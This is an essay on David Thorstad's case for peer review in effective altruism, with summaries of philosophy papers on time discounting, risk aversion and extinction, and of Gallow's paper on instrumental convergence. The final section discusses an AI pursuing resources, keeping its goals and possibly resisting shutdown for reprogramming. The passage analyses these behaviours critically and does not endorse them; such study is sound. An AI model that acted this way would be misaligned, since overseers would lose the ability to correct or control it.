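# David Thorstad's "Papers I learned from" series and his case for peer-reviewed scholarship in effective altruism and AI safety

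## Thorstad's blog and his argument for peer review

David Thorstad, an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University, writes *Reflective Altruism*, a blog about the effective altruism (EA) movement. Members of the movement try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and many of them work on risks from artificial intelligence. Much of the movement's research is forum writing, meaning posts on the EA Forum, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or a blog, where readers comment after publication. Thorstad wants more of this research to go through peer review, in which independent, usually anonymous specialists assess a manuscript before publication and advise an editor to accept it, reject it or ask for a revision.

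Thorstad received his doctorate from Harvard in 2020 and then worked at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford institute for academic research on how to do good most effectively. He co-edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Hilary Greaves and Jacob Barrett. PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers, lists it as a 2025 book from Oxford University Press. Longtermism is the view that, in a large class of decisions, the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future.

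Thorstad doubts longtermism but shares much of the philosophy that leads other people to it. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) said he was sympathetic to consequentialism (outcomes decide which acts are right), totalism (a population's value is the sum of the wellbeing in it), maximising expected value, and even "fanaticism", the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh a modest good that is certain. But he rejects the claim that humanity now faces a high risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss. He also disagrees with effective altruists about method and does not consider himself one.

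Thorstad started the blog in December 2022 as *Ineffective Altruism* and renamed it within months because readers found the title more hostile than he had intended. Many of his posts are between 3,000 and 5,000 words, and he groups them into series. Some of the blog's funding has come from people he criticises. Thorstad asked for $1,000 on the funding site Manifund to cover two years of web hosting and audio. Austin Chen of Manifund offered about twice that, and said he agreed "a lot" with Thorstad on peer review but disagreed with him on much else.

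### "Papers I learned from"

Thorstad meant the blog to deal mainly with academic papers and books, but by the spring of 2023 he thought it had drifted away from them. One of his remedies was a series on other people's work, which he planned to start with papers by the philosophers Harry Lloyd, Richard Pettigrew and Emma Curran. The series began between December 2023 and December 2024, probably in the first half of 2024, judging by his progress notes for his funders.

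In a second post with the same title as the first, Thorstad (2024), in *Blog update*, gave the purpose of the series: to highlight papers that had informed his own thinking and to draw attention to what might follow from them. As of December 2024 it had three parts:

- Part 1, on Lloyd's defence of pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later;
- Part 2, on Pettigrew's paper about what some leading theories of risk-averse choice imply for longtermism;
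- Part 3, a reply to Pettigrew by Nikhil Venkatesh and Kacper Kowalczyk.

Curran's paper was not among them. Thorstad liked having the authors speak for themselves in Part 3 and wanted to continue that way. He had tentatively secured a guest post from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. After that he had no firm plans for the series. The blog itself continued, and the EA Forum (2025) lists a cross-post of the tenth part of another series, "Epistemics", from 26 December 2025.

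Thorstad's "Epistemics" series, not "Papers I learned from", contains his argument about how effective altruists should publish. A reader could accept everything in one series and reject the other.

### How journal review differs from forum comments and commissioned reviews

Effective altruists use "epistemics" for the practices that shape knowledge, belief and opinion in a community. In Part 1 of the series, from 29 April 2023, Thorstad raised three concerns about the movement's epistemics: donors' influence on research, the movement's ways of publishing, and its deference to a few celebrated figures. Besides the lack of peer review, he criticized how forum writing uses citations. It cites fewer works than scholarship does, he wrote, and often cites more forum writing, so a circle of like-minded authors who cite one another can be mistaken for a consensus. He added that many of these authors,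 including some whose texts the movement treats as canonical, have no terminal degree in the field they write about.

In "Epistemics (Part 3: Peer review)", from 24 June 2023, Thorstad lists six features of how journals assess manuscripts and contrasts each with what happens in effective altruism. He mostly treats posts and foundation reports together, but they differ enough to need separate columns.

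| Feature | Journal article | Forum post | Foundation report with commissioned reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | An independent scholarly publisher | A blog or forum, often devoted to one cause | The foundation itself |
| Timing of review | Before publication | After publication | Usually before publication |
| Reviewers | Leading specialists, usually with a PhD and relevant publications | Anyone who cares to comment | People the foundation picks, some with thin publication records |
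| Anonymity | Authors do not learn who the reviewers are; in many fields reviewers do not learn who the authors are | No system of anonymous review | The foundation tends to tell authors who the reviewers are |
| Reviewers' power | Typically two or more reviewers recommend acceptance, rejection or revision | None | Rarely any power to reject or to require changes |
| Decision to publish | Editors decide after one or more rounds | The author has already published | Virtually certain from the start |

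Thorstad favors anonymous review because a reviewer who is named to the author and paid by the foundation behind the report has good reason to soften criticism and add praise. If the foundation also posts the review online, most of its readers will be committed effective altruists, which gives the reviewer another reason to be gentle. Thorstad also thinks that a reviewer who can neither block a manuscript nor insist on changes is only expressing an opinion. He accepts that many effective altruists show drafts to colleagues first, but points out that academics do this too and regard it as preparation for review.

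The foundation he has in mind is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of the movement. He had reviewed one of its reports himself, Joseph Carlsmith's on power-seeking AI, and put the risk much lower than Carlsmith did. In 2023 he wrote that he had never heard of Open Philanthropy scrapping a report after negative reviews, though he allowed that it might have happened occasionally. Bouchard (2026) proposed in an EA Forum post, *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*, that organisations buy outside reviews, and Thorstad asked in a comment on 28 May what would happen if the reviews were negative. He wrote that Open Philanthropy used to commission quite a number of academic reviews for its better-known reports, that some were unenthusiastic, and that the foundation did not always act on them.

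Thorstad is well placed to know, but he named no report in either place and did not say what action the foundation should have taken. Journal editors also overrule referees, and a foundation that posts critical reviews beside its report shows readers objections that most journals withhold. But journal authors normally have to answer the referees to be published, which is not required of an author whose report will come out regardless.

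Thorstad applies the same standard to himself. He spends perhaps four hours on an average blog post, which nobody vets, and perhaps four months on an average paper, which is vetted intensively. He is among the foremost experts on the subjects of his papers, but not on those of his posts. He even advises his readers to stop reading the blog and turn to the academic literature on peer review. The comparison between his posts and papers is a fair warning about blogs, but it does not isolate the effect of review, because his papers also get far more time and cover subjects he knows better. A post that a leading expert spent four months on might be very good without any referee.

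### Does review improve and sort papers?

Thorstad gives effective altruists two reasons to care about peer review. The first is that it improves manuscripts and separates stronger ones from weaker ones. He cites three pieces of research to support this.

One is a survey by the consultant Mark Ware, with Mike Monkman handling the data. Research Information's *Academics back peer review but want improvements* gives the sample as 3,040 academics. Of these, 93% disagreed that peer review is unnecessary, 85% agreed that it greatly helps scientific communication, and 83% believed that without it there would be no control. 90% named the quality of the published paper as the area where peer review was most effective. Thorstad also reports that 89% thought it had improved their own last published paper, by correcting scientific errors as well as tidying the language.

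These are opinions from people whose careers depend on the system. The study also had an interested sponsor, since Ware (2008) wrote *Peer Review* for the Publishing Research Consortium, whose founding partners are three associations of publishers. Thorstad called the survey recent, but it was about fifteen years old when he cited it. It is older than both LessWrong and the EA Forum, so the respondents could hardly have been comparing journals with either. The executive summary, which Digital Scholarship excerpts, also mentions "sizeable pockets of discontent" among respondents and raises the concern that the most productive reviewers are overloaded. The 89% figure is the most useful because it concerns a particular paper that the respondent knew well, but it leaves out every paper that referees kept from publication.

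In *Big names or big ideas* (2015), the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied whether the panels that score grant proposals for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can predict how the research will turn out. They followed more than 130,000 funded grants from 1980 to 2008 (Thorstad gives the end date as 2005) and compared each grant's score with the publications, citations and patents that resulted. According to the abstract, which beSpacific reprints, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* adds that for each 10-point drop in score, a grant was 19% less likely to produce a high-impact publication and 14% less likely to produce a patent. The relationship held after Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's publication record, earlier grants, institution and career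 stage, which suggests that the reviewers, who know who the applicants are, were not simply rewarding famous names.

Thorstad rightly observes that the comparison covers only funded proposals, and that the rejected ones would probably have done worse. On average, then, the panels can tell better proposals from worse, but they are much less good at ranking the strongest ones. Among applications in the top 20 percentiles, the score accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how productive the grants were. Grant review also differs from journal review in that the panel judges a plan rather than a finished paper.

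As evidence about journals, Thorstad cites David Card and Stefano DellaVigna's *What Do Editors Maximize?* (2020), which examines submissions to four leading economics journals. The paper compares the original referees' recommendations with each submission's later Google Scholar citations, using a scale that behaves like a logarithm for large counts but can also handle papers with no citations. More favourable recommendations were correlated with more citations. This may partly be because a favourable report makes publication in a top journal more likely, and papers in top journals attract more readers. The correlation also does not show that individual verdicts are reliable. Papers that journals had already accepted have not fared particularly well when researchers resubmitted them with cosmetic changes, and Thorstad concedes that the system is "at times arbitrary".

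Citations and publications measure how much other researchers use a piece of work. That is some evidence of quality, but a mistaken paper can be widely cited, and effective altruists most need to know whether a claim is true. More importantly, none of the three studies compares journals with forums. They give reason to think that expert reviewers can tell better work from worse, but they don't show whether a crowd of commenters would do it less well.

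Arvan, Bright and Heesen, in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, make a theoretical case that a crowd would judge papers better than journal reviewers do. They argue that open discussion will on average bring more reviewers to each article, and that more reviewers will tend to judge better than few. They start from the practice in parts of mathematics and physics, where authors post papers on a public server for open discussion, alongside the journals. This practice is a little awkward for Thorstad, who asks why anyone would hold moral questions to a lower standard than physics, where he says nobody would read a paper by an untrained author who didn't intend to publish in a journal. Physicists do read unreviewed papers, though mostly by trained authors.

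The second step rests on an old theorem in probability. Suppose that each reviewer, independently of the others, has a 60% chance of judging a paper correctly. A majority of three will then be right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85% of the time. But if each reviewer has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time and a majority of 25 only 15%. Adding reviewers who copy one another makes little difference. The result therefore depends on whether commenters are competent and independent. Thorstad says forums lack both qualities, because commenters are rarely specialists and the venues lean towards the movement's established views. If he is right, the theorem does not support the case for forums. However, he offers no measurement of either quality, and a technical post on AI may attract readers who know the subject better than a journal's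 referees would.

Journal referees have leanings too. In a comment on the EA Forum, Thorstad recalled submitting "Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk". He had written in the draft that, under many assumptions, correcting these mistakes would leave the value of reducing existential risk far from astronomical. A referee found this too weak, because in the referee's view the only assumptions worth considering made that value extremely small. Thorstad changed the sentence, and in the published version he claims that under many assumptions short-termist interventions are better than long-termist ones. He tells the story without complaint, to explain why his papers are worded as they are. The referee may well have been right, but the review moved the paper towards what its specialist audience already believed, which is close to what Thorstad fears from comments on a forum.

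### Do outsiders take unreviewed work seriously?

Thorstad's other reason, which holds whether or not review works, is that academics ignore most of the unreviewed writing by effective altruists. They make strong and controversial claims, for instance that artificial agents may soon kill everyone, and they want people outside the movement to act on them. In his account, academics see authors without the usual credentials making such claims very confidently, notice errors where the writing touches their own field, and conclude that most of it is not worth reading or answering.

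He supports this description mainly by asserting that almost any faculty member at a leading university would say the same. His one worked example is Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022 to work on the safety of advanced AI. Thorstad quotes a critique whose authors judged most of Conjecture's public research to be "low-quality" and thought that, even taken together, it would not meet the bar for a workshop paper, which is short and lightly reviewed. They advised the company to develop theories it could test empirically and to set up internal peer review. Thorstad considered this a very minimal demand, well short of what a journal requires. Conjecture called the critique "a hit piece" and declined to engage with it in detail, which Thorstad took as a bad sign.

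Thorstad does not dwell on where the critique of Conjecture came from. It appeared under a pseudonym on the EA Forum in June 2023, and no journal had vetted it. The critics were writing for the movement on its own forum, so the critique is poor evidence of what outside scholars think. It also complicates his picture of forum comments, because the critics hid their names, as referees do, and applied something like an academic standard without softening it. But they did not have a referee's power, since Conjecture's research was already public and the company could dismiss the criticism and carry on.

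Thorstad's rejection letters are better evidence for the second reason. He reports that when leading journals reject his papers on effective altruism, they most often say that the positions he criticises are too poor to deserve comment. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his paper on whether AI systems would seek power, and described the arguments it examined as ranging from "silly napkin-math" to "speculative metaphysics". The editor worried that "publishing a critical takedown of these arguments could lend legitimacy" to their appearance of doing science.

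One editor's letter can't show what academics in general think, and Thorstad is reporting on his own rejections. The letter does support his claim that some academics dismiss this work altogether. But the editor objected to the arguments themselves, so submitting them to a journal would not have answered the objection unless the referees had also improved them. The dismissal also affects critics. If journals reject a rebuttal because they consider its target unworthy of attention, the target continues to circulate on the forums, and the rebuttal has to appear there too, or on a blog.

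## Three featured papers on the long-term future

The first three papers in Thorstad's series are about how much the distant future should count when people decide what to do now.

### Lloyd on nearness in time

Almost all philosophers who write about pure time preference reject it. Thorstad also thinks it is false, and has written that this is why he does not rely on it in his own arguments. He still opened the series with a paper defending it. If he accepted the paper's conclusion, he would have a ready objection to longtermism.

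*Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021), a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, defends "Robust Temporalism", the claim that nearness in time always strengthens certain moral duties, including the duty to save. A Robust Temporalist can agree that a death in a century is as bad as a death tomorrow and still think that the duty to prevent tomorrow's is stronger. Other philosophers have used time as a rough stand-in for factors such as remoteness of kinship, but Lloyd holds that time itself matters.

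Lloyd starts with a thought experiment in which a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker can stop one of two missiles. The smaller will kill all 5,000 people in one town five days from now, and the larger will kill all 6,000 people in another town seventy years from now. Many of the people Lloyd discussed the case with thought she should stop the smaller one.

Lloyd's opponents often cite a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, in which 64% of respondents called a death next year and a death in 100 years equally bad. Lloyd answers that the question was about how bad the deaths were, not about duty, and that other results from the survey support his view. The median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives a century from now to match one that saves 100 this year. But Frederick himself suspected that respondents take such questions as a hint that future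 lives should count for less, and that some doubted whether the distant benefits would arrive. The survey suggests that discounting is common, but it doesn't show that time alone is the reason.

The usual objection to Robust Temporalism is that a person's date of birth is as morally irrelevant as their race or sex. Lloyd replies with an analogy to special obligations. Many philosophers think that people owe more to their families, friends and compatriots than to strangers, because of the relationships between them. He argues that nearness in time is a relationship of this kind.

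At any moment, a person cannot affect past events or events so far away that an influence would have to travel faster than light to reach them in time. Lloyd calls all other events the person's "region of moral concern", because nobody can have a duty to influence anything outside it. The woman in the bunker today and a resident of the first town in five days have nearly the same region. A resident of the second town in seventy years cannot affect the decades in between. The woman therefore shares a moral burden with the first resident that she does not share with the second, and Lloyd thinks this can strengthen her duty to help. The account does not imply that people should favour those who live nearby, because if two strangers in different places would die at the same future moment, their regions overlap equally with the rescuer's.

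The answer is ingenious, but the analogy to friendship is weak. Friends have a history together and care about each other, whereas two people can share a region of moral concern without knowing of each other. Lloyd offers no general theory of which relationships create special obligations, and he does not fully define "degree of overlap", partly because spacetime may be unbounded. He claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to his critics. The argument also covers only beings who can have duties themselves, so it gives no reason to prefer an animal alive now to one alive in a century. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek also appeal to special duties and overlapping moral concern, alongside other considerations such as equality.

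### Does discounting make choices inconsistent?

If the duty to save weakens by the same percentage every year, a person's ranking of two rescues never changes merely because time passes. But the strength of the duty falls towards zero. At 1% a year, saving one person today would take priority over saving a billion people a little more than 2,000 years from now. Lloyd finds this extremely implausible, so he proposes that the duty weakens with time but never falls below some minimum. His analogy supports this too, since special obligations add to people's general duty to save strangers rather than replace it.

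The drawback is inconsistency over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the duty has full strength for a death today, half strength for one in 50 years and 40% strength for one in 100 years. An agent must choose between saving 100 people in 50 years and saving 150 people in 100 years. Weighted by the strength of the duty, the later rescue counts for more today (60 to 50), but in 50 years the earlier one will count for more (100 to 75). The agent therefore has a moral reason today to prevent herself from later doing what will then be her duty.

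Lloyd admits this sounds odd, especially for someone who knows she will always do what is right. But he thinks special obligations already produce the same pattern. He imagines a man setting up a charitable foundation whose wife is an archaeologist of ancient Mesopotamia. A reliable oracle tells the man that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. The man has a reason now to bind the foundation permanently to a museum of Mesopotamia, although he knows he will later have a stronger reason to spend the money on cancer research. If his obligations can change this way without any mistake on his part, a changing duty to save is not obviously a mistake either.

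The reply rebuts the charge that inconsistency is always irrational. However, the husband's obligations change because he enters a new marriage, while in the rescue case only the date changes. Lloyd's critics dispute whether a change of date can alter someone's obligations as a new marriage does.

Lloyd applies his view to a comparison from the longtermist literature. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a life for about $3,500. On the most favourable estimate he considers, spending the same money on reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology would add 500 future lives in expectation, most of them very distant. He grants for the sake of argument that creating a good life matters as much as saving one. The malaria charity is then the better use of the money if our duty towards very distant people is somewhat less than 1/500 as strong as our duty towards people alive today, which he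 finds reasonably plausible.

Much depends on the estimate, because at the expensive end of the same range an extra future life costs $7,000 and the malaria charity is the better choice even without discounting. The minimum that Lloyd needs to avoid absurdity also limits how far his view can count against longtermism. If one person today should never take priority over a billion people in the future, the minimum can't be below about one billionth. Robust Temporalism therefore makes longtermist projects harder to justify, but it would still favor one that could credibly add more than a billion lives for the price of saving one.

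### Pettigrew on risk and extinction

Pettigrew's challenge would stand even if time made no difference. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, accepts for the sake of argument that the best outcome is the one with the most happiness minus suffering. He denies that people must therefore choose whatever has the highest expected value. He argues that consequentialism is a view about which outcomes are best, and that it leaves open how to choose when nobody knows which outcome will follow.

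His example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but choosing the first seems quite rational.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility permits this choice. For a risk-averse chooser, the rule gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Its general form is:

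**REU = Σ [r(probability of x or better) − r(probability of better than x)] × u(x)**

Here u(x) is the value of outcome x, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The risk function r rises continuously from 0 to 1 and represents the chooser's attitude to risk. If r leaves probabilities unchanged, the bracketed term is the probability of x and the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r squares them, the worst outcomes get more weight and the best get less.

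An example with invented numbers shows how this bears on extinction. A miserable future has a value of −100, extinction 0 and a happy future +100, and r squares probabilities. An intervention lowers the chance of extinction from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the chances of misery and happiness in proportion.

| | Misery (−100) | Extinction (0) | Happiness (+100) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities before | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 10 |
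| Risk weights before | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.09 | −27 |
| Probabilities after | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 12 |
| Risk weights after | 0.4224 | 0.448 | 0.1296 | −29.28 |

Before the intervention, the weight on misery is 1² − 0.8² = 0.36 and the weight on happiness is 0.3² = 0.09, so the risk-weighted value is −36 + 9 = −27. Afterwards, the weights are 1² − 0.76² = 0.4224 and 0.36² = 0.1296, and the value falls to −42.24 + 12.96 = −29.28. Someone with this attitude to risk should therefore refuse the intervention, even though it raises expected utility from 10 to 12.

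Pettigrew's own model has four possible futures: a long happy one, a long miserable one, a middling one and extinction within a century. The two long futures each last a billion years, and the misery in one is as great as the happiness in the other. He assumes the happy one is 100 times more likely. A donor can leave things as they are or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund makes extinction slightly less likely, and the Quiet End Foundation makes a painless extinction slightly more likely. Giving to the Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected utility.

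He then raises probabilities to the power of 1.5 rather than squaring them. Someone with this moderate aversion to risk would accept a guaranteed 35 new species in place of an even chance of 100 or none. The miserable future gets almost five times as much weight as the happy one, although it is far less likely. This reverses the ranking of the three options, so the donor should support the Quiet End Foundation.

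The reversal holds for any starting probability of extinction, but it depends on other numbers. With Pettigrew's figures, the Happy Future Fund ranks higher again at an exponent of about 1.4. It also ranks higher at 1.5 if art, science and other achievements make the long happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable as its pleasure alone. If both charities also improve whichever future comes about, the Happy Future Fund soon ranks higher at 1.5, though not for people who are considerably more averse to risk.

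### Choosing on other people's behalf

So far the argument applies only to donors who are averse to risk. Pettigrew extends it to everyone through a case about eight hikers roped together on a mountain. The leader must decide whether to climb a dangerous section, where a fall would badly injure them all, and she has no time to consult the others. The hikers agree on how good it would be to reach the summit and how bad it would be to get injured, but five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, against the majority's wishes. He concludes that when a decision could harm other people, the chooser should combine those people's attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the more cautious ones.

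This is a weaker version of a principle of Buchak's. She holds that when we do not know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew finds that too strict, because even a one-in-a-million chance that the person is that cautious would decide the choice. He also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable citizens consider them too dangerous. But most people are averse to risk, and he expects future populations to be too. The combined attitude might therefore be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation, whatever the donor's own attitude to risk.

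He does not give exact weights for combining people's attitudes, so he cannot show that the result would reverse the ranking. He says the argument is not definitive. The hikers also differ from future generations in an important way, since all eight exist whatever the leader decides.

One could also resist the argument by questioning Buchak's theory. An earlier draft, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022), considers a version of Sheila's case with two trips. On the second trip, the risky reserve has 100 new species in the circumstances in which the first risky reserve has none. If Sheila plays safe both times, she sees 98 species, but if she takes both risks, she is certain to see 100. Pettigrew answers that if she knows about both choices in advance, she will see that the risks cancel out and take them. If she doesn't know, he argues, playing safe twice is not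 a mistake, because people who maximise expected utility can also end up with a worse pair of choices when they learn something between the two choices.

Pettigrew ended that draft "not satisfied that I have identified any point at which this argument goes wrong", though he hoped there was one, and said the argument cast doubt on longtermists' reasoning. By August he was more reserved. Many readers will think such a conclusion refutes the longtermist's account of value or the consequentialism behind it. On his overall verdict, Pettigrew writes, "I confess, I don't know." He wants readers to think harder about risk, not to redirect their donations or abandon effective altruism. Thorstad calls the implication for longtermism "surprising", a fair description that does not commit him to accepting it.

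### Three replies from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh

The philosophy journal *The Monist* published Pettigrew's paper in the same issue as a reply, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024). Kowalczyk and Venkatesh begin by denying that people should defer to others' attitudes to risk. If such an attitude is only a person's own judgement about how to pursue their goals, they see little reason for anyone else to adopt it, except that person's legal proxy or elected representative. If it reflects the person's real interests, they see a different problem, which they illustrate with two policies.

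| | First policy: 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance | Second policy: 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Small benefit | Small benefit | Small benefit | Large benefit | Nothing | Small benefit |
| Bob | Large benefit | Nothing | Nothing | Small benefit | Small benefit | Nothing |

Under Buchak's theory, Ann may prefer the first policy because it guarantees her something. Bob may prefer it because he will probably get nothing anyway and would rather have a small chance of the large benefit. Yet both policies offer the same chances of the same pattern of benefits, with Ann and Bob swapped, so an impartial policymaker would apparently have no reason to prefer either one. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that attitudes to risk probably do not reflect people's interests. They concede that one could instead reject their version of impartiality, a point an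 anonymous referee pressed them to clarify.

They also have a simpler explanation of the hikers' case, which is that the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. It explains the hikers' case better, but it may not help longtermists much, because people in a miserable future would not have consented to their suffering either. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do not claim that the duty exists, and one could argue that the chance of such a future is too small for the duty to apply.

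Deference becomes harder still when a decision determines who will exist. This is a version of the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Many choices change which people are born, so they don't simply make the same people better or worse off. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that these choices also change which attitudes to risk future people have. They imagine someone who can have a child in her twenties, with an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, or a different child in her thirties, who is certain to have a moderately good one. The first child would grow up cautious, which favours waiting for the certain outcome, while the second would grow up to love risk, which favours the gamble. Whichever child she has, deferring to that child's attitude implies that she should have made the other choice.

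One could avoid this by judging each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist under it. But then a parent might have to raise a child in a slightly less pleasant city rather than a suburb, just because city children grow up to like risk and so would rate the same gamble more highly.

Pettigrew's partial defence is that if a risk would be wrong for each possible population taken separately, it is also wrong when nobody knows which population will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be averse to risk, and point out that the puzzles return if populations are averse to different degrees. Their examples make Pettigrew's method look unworkable as a general rule, but they do not show that the populations in his model's four futures differ enough in their attitudes to risk to raise the puzzles there.

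Both objections are to the step from a donor's own caution to a duty for everyone, so they don't apply to a donor who is risk-averse on her own account, or to one who follows Buchak and defaults to caution. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept this and then challenge Pettigrew's claim that a risk-averse person should hasten extinction in our actual situation. If this objection succeeds, it defeats both versions of his argument.

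They argue that anyone who fears a miserable future could try to prevent its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. For any given reduction in the chance of misery, making good futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely. In the invented example above, cutting the chance of misery from 0.20 to 0.16 raises the risk-weighted value from −27 to −20.44 if the difference is added to the chance of extinction, and to −17.88 if it is added to the chance of happiness.

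They also doubt that anyone could bring about a quiet end. People want children, so voluntary extinction would almost certainly fail, and the remaining methods, such as runaway climate change or a great war, would make life worse for any survivors. This undermines Pettigrew's assumption that the Quiet End Foundation could lower the chance of a miserable future, or could improve later lives as readily as its rival.

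They do find that Buchak's theory weakens one familiar reason for keeping humanity alive, that it might later prevent disasters elsewhere. In their example, any civilisation on this planet or one other has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia. If humanity waits, it has an even chance of being able to stop civilisation from arising on the other planet. With a risk function that squares probabilities, immediate extinction has a value of −2 and waiting has a value of −15.5, so the theory favours immediate extinction even though waiting might let humanity prevent the gamble it wants to avoid. They leave open whether this is a serious reason to abandon the theory.

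None of the three replies rejects risk-weighted expected utility, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that early extinction might be better than late extinction if those were the only options. A risk-averse longtermist can therefore accept all of the replies' objections to hastening extinction and may still have reason not to prevent it. In the table of invented numbers, lowering the chance of extinction makes things worse even if nobody can raise it. Such a person has more reason to make the future better than to make it longer, unless work to prevent extinction also improves later lives enough.

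## Papers on whether AI would seek power, and their reception on forums

Thorstad next wanted to feature a paper about a threat to the long-term future rather than about its value. It is unclear whether J. Dmitri Gallow's planned guest post ever appeared, but Gallow (2024) had already published *Instrumental divergence*, a paper on instrumental convergence, in *Philosophical Studies*.

### Bostrom's argument

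In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, such as making paperclips or calculating the digits of pi. He combined this orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means are useful for almost any final goal. He listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. An AI whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi could use more computers, and people might switch it off or own things it could use. Bostrom thought the two theses outlined an argument that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence, though he hedged the claim and never set the argument out in full.

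Gallow splits the thesis of instrumental convergence into two claims. The first is that things like resources and technology would be useful to an agent if it had them. The second is that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Only the second predicts behaviour, and it does not follow from the first. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because it would take too much of his time and he might well fail. Thorstad draws the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, citing Gallow, and the EA Forum post *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* also adopts it.

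Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence would face much smaller downsides than a human would. He answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this assumes something about the superintelligence's desires, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't justify. His answer addresses only part of the objection, because greater ability also makes success more likely, whatever the agent wants.

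### Choosing with random desires

Gallow grants Bostrom's assumptions that a superintelligence would have desires and that, without careful design, those desires would be like a random draw from all possible ones, though he thinks people could reasonably dispute both. He then imagines a list of every way the whole history of the world might go and gives each history a random number for how well it would satisfy the agent. The number has the same average for every history and is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. The numbers are also independent, so knowing how much the agent likes one history doesn't help predict how much it likes another.

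The agent picks the option with the highest expected value. Gallow counts a means as convergent if the agent would choose it more often than chance, such as more than one time in ten when there are ten options. He finds that most of the means on Bostrom's list do not meet even this weak standard.

Given any two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. If a set of desires favours the first, flipping each number to the other side of the average gives an equally probable set that favours the second. But with three or more options, some can be more likely than others to be the best, and Gallow finds three biases.

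The agent is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with a certain outcome has a single random number as its value, while a coin toss between two outcomes has the average of two, and averages tend to be less extreme. So the certain option is more likely to be the best available (and also the worst). Gallow measures this by √(Σp²), where the p's are the probabilities of an option's possible outcomes. It is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss. If values follow a bell curve and the agent must choose between one certain option and two separate coin tosses, it will choose the certain one about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%.

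The agent is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. There are three possible histories: it keeps its desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. If the values of these histories are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is the best of the three with probability 1/3. If the agent keeps its desires, it can choose whichever of the first two histories it prefers, so keeping them is better with probability 2/3.

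The same reasoning implies a bias towards options that allow more choices later. If five prizes come up one at a time and the agent can take only one, the first is the best with probability 1/5, so the agent turns it down with probability 4/5. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that stick to a plan and in agents that reconsider at every step, though its size may differ.

The figure of 2/3 comes from counting outcomes and leaves out almost everything else about a decision. If the two outcomes that stay open are nearly alike, the second adds little and the probability falls towards 1/2. If keeping both open has a drawback, the bias can disappear. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a drawback worth 0.2 lowers the probability to about 47%. The figure also doesn't show which decisions a real AI would face. Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to those decisions, so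 he can only say that the agent would rather keep its desires than change them in a great many cases.

### From the biases to catastrophe

Gallow concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's conclusion. An agent that prefers to leave little to chance would not necessarily try to get rid of people. People are unpredictable, but the attempt's success would depend on how they responded, which is also hard to predict. The same bias may count against an agent improving its own thinking, one of the items on Bostrom's list, because doing so makes its later choices harder to foresee.

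A preference for more choices also differs from a preference for survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If the game can last ten rounds, ten of the eleven possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play. A future without people might also contain fewer choices, because other agents tend to force an agent to make decisions.

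Gallow confirms only one item on the list, the bias towards keeping one's desires. This bias might lead an AI to resist being shut down for reprogramming. But people could also help the AI get what it wants, and other considerations may outweigh the bias in any real decision.

He also stresses that "more likely" does not mean "likely". Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. This is a fair warning, but many different plans could lead to catastrophe. If half of all plans used up resources that people need, the danger would be large even though each plan was improbable.

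### Comments on Gallow's draft

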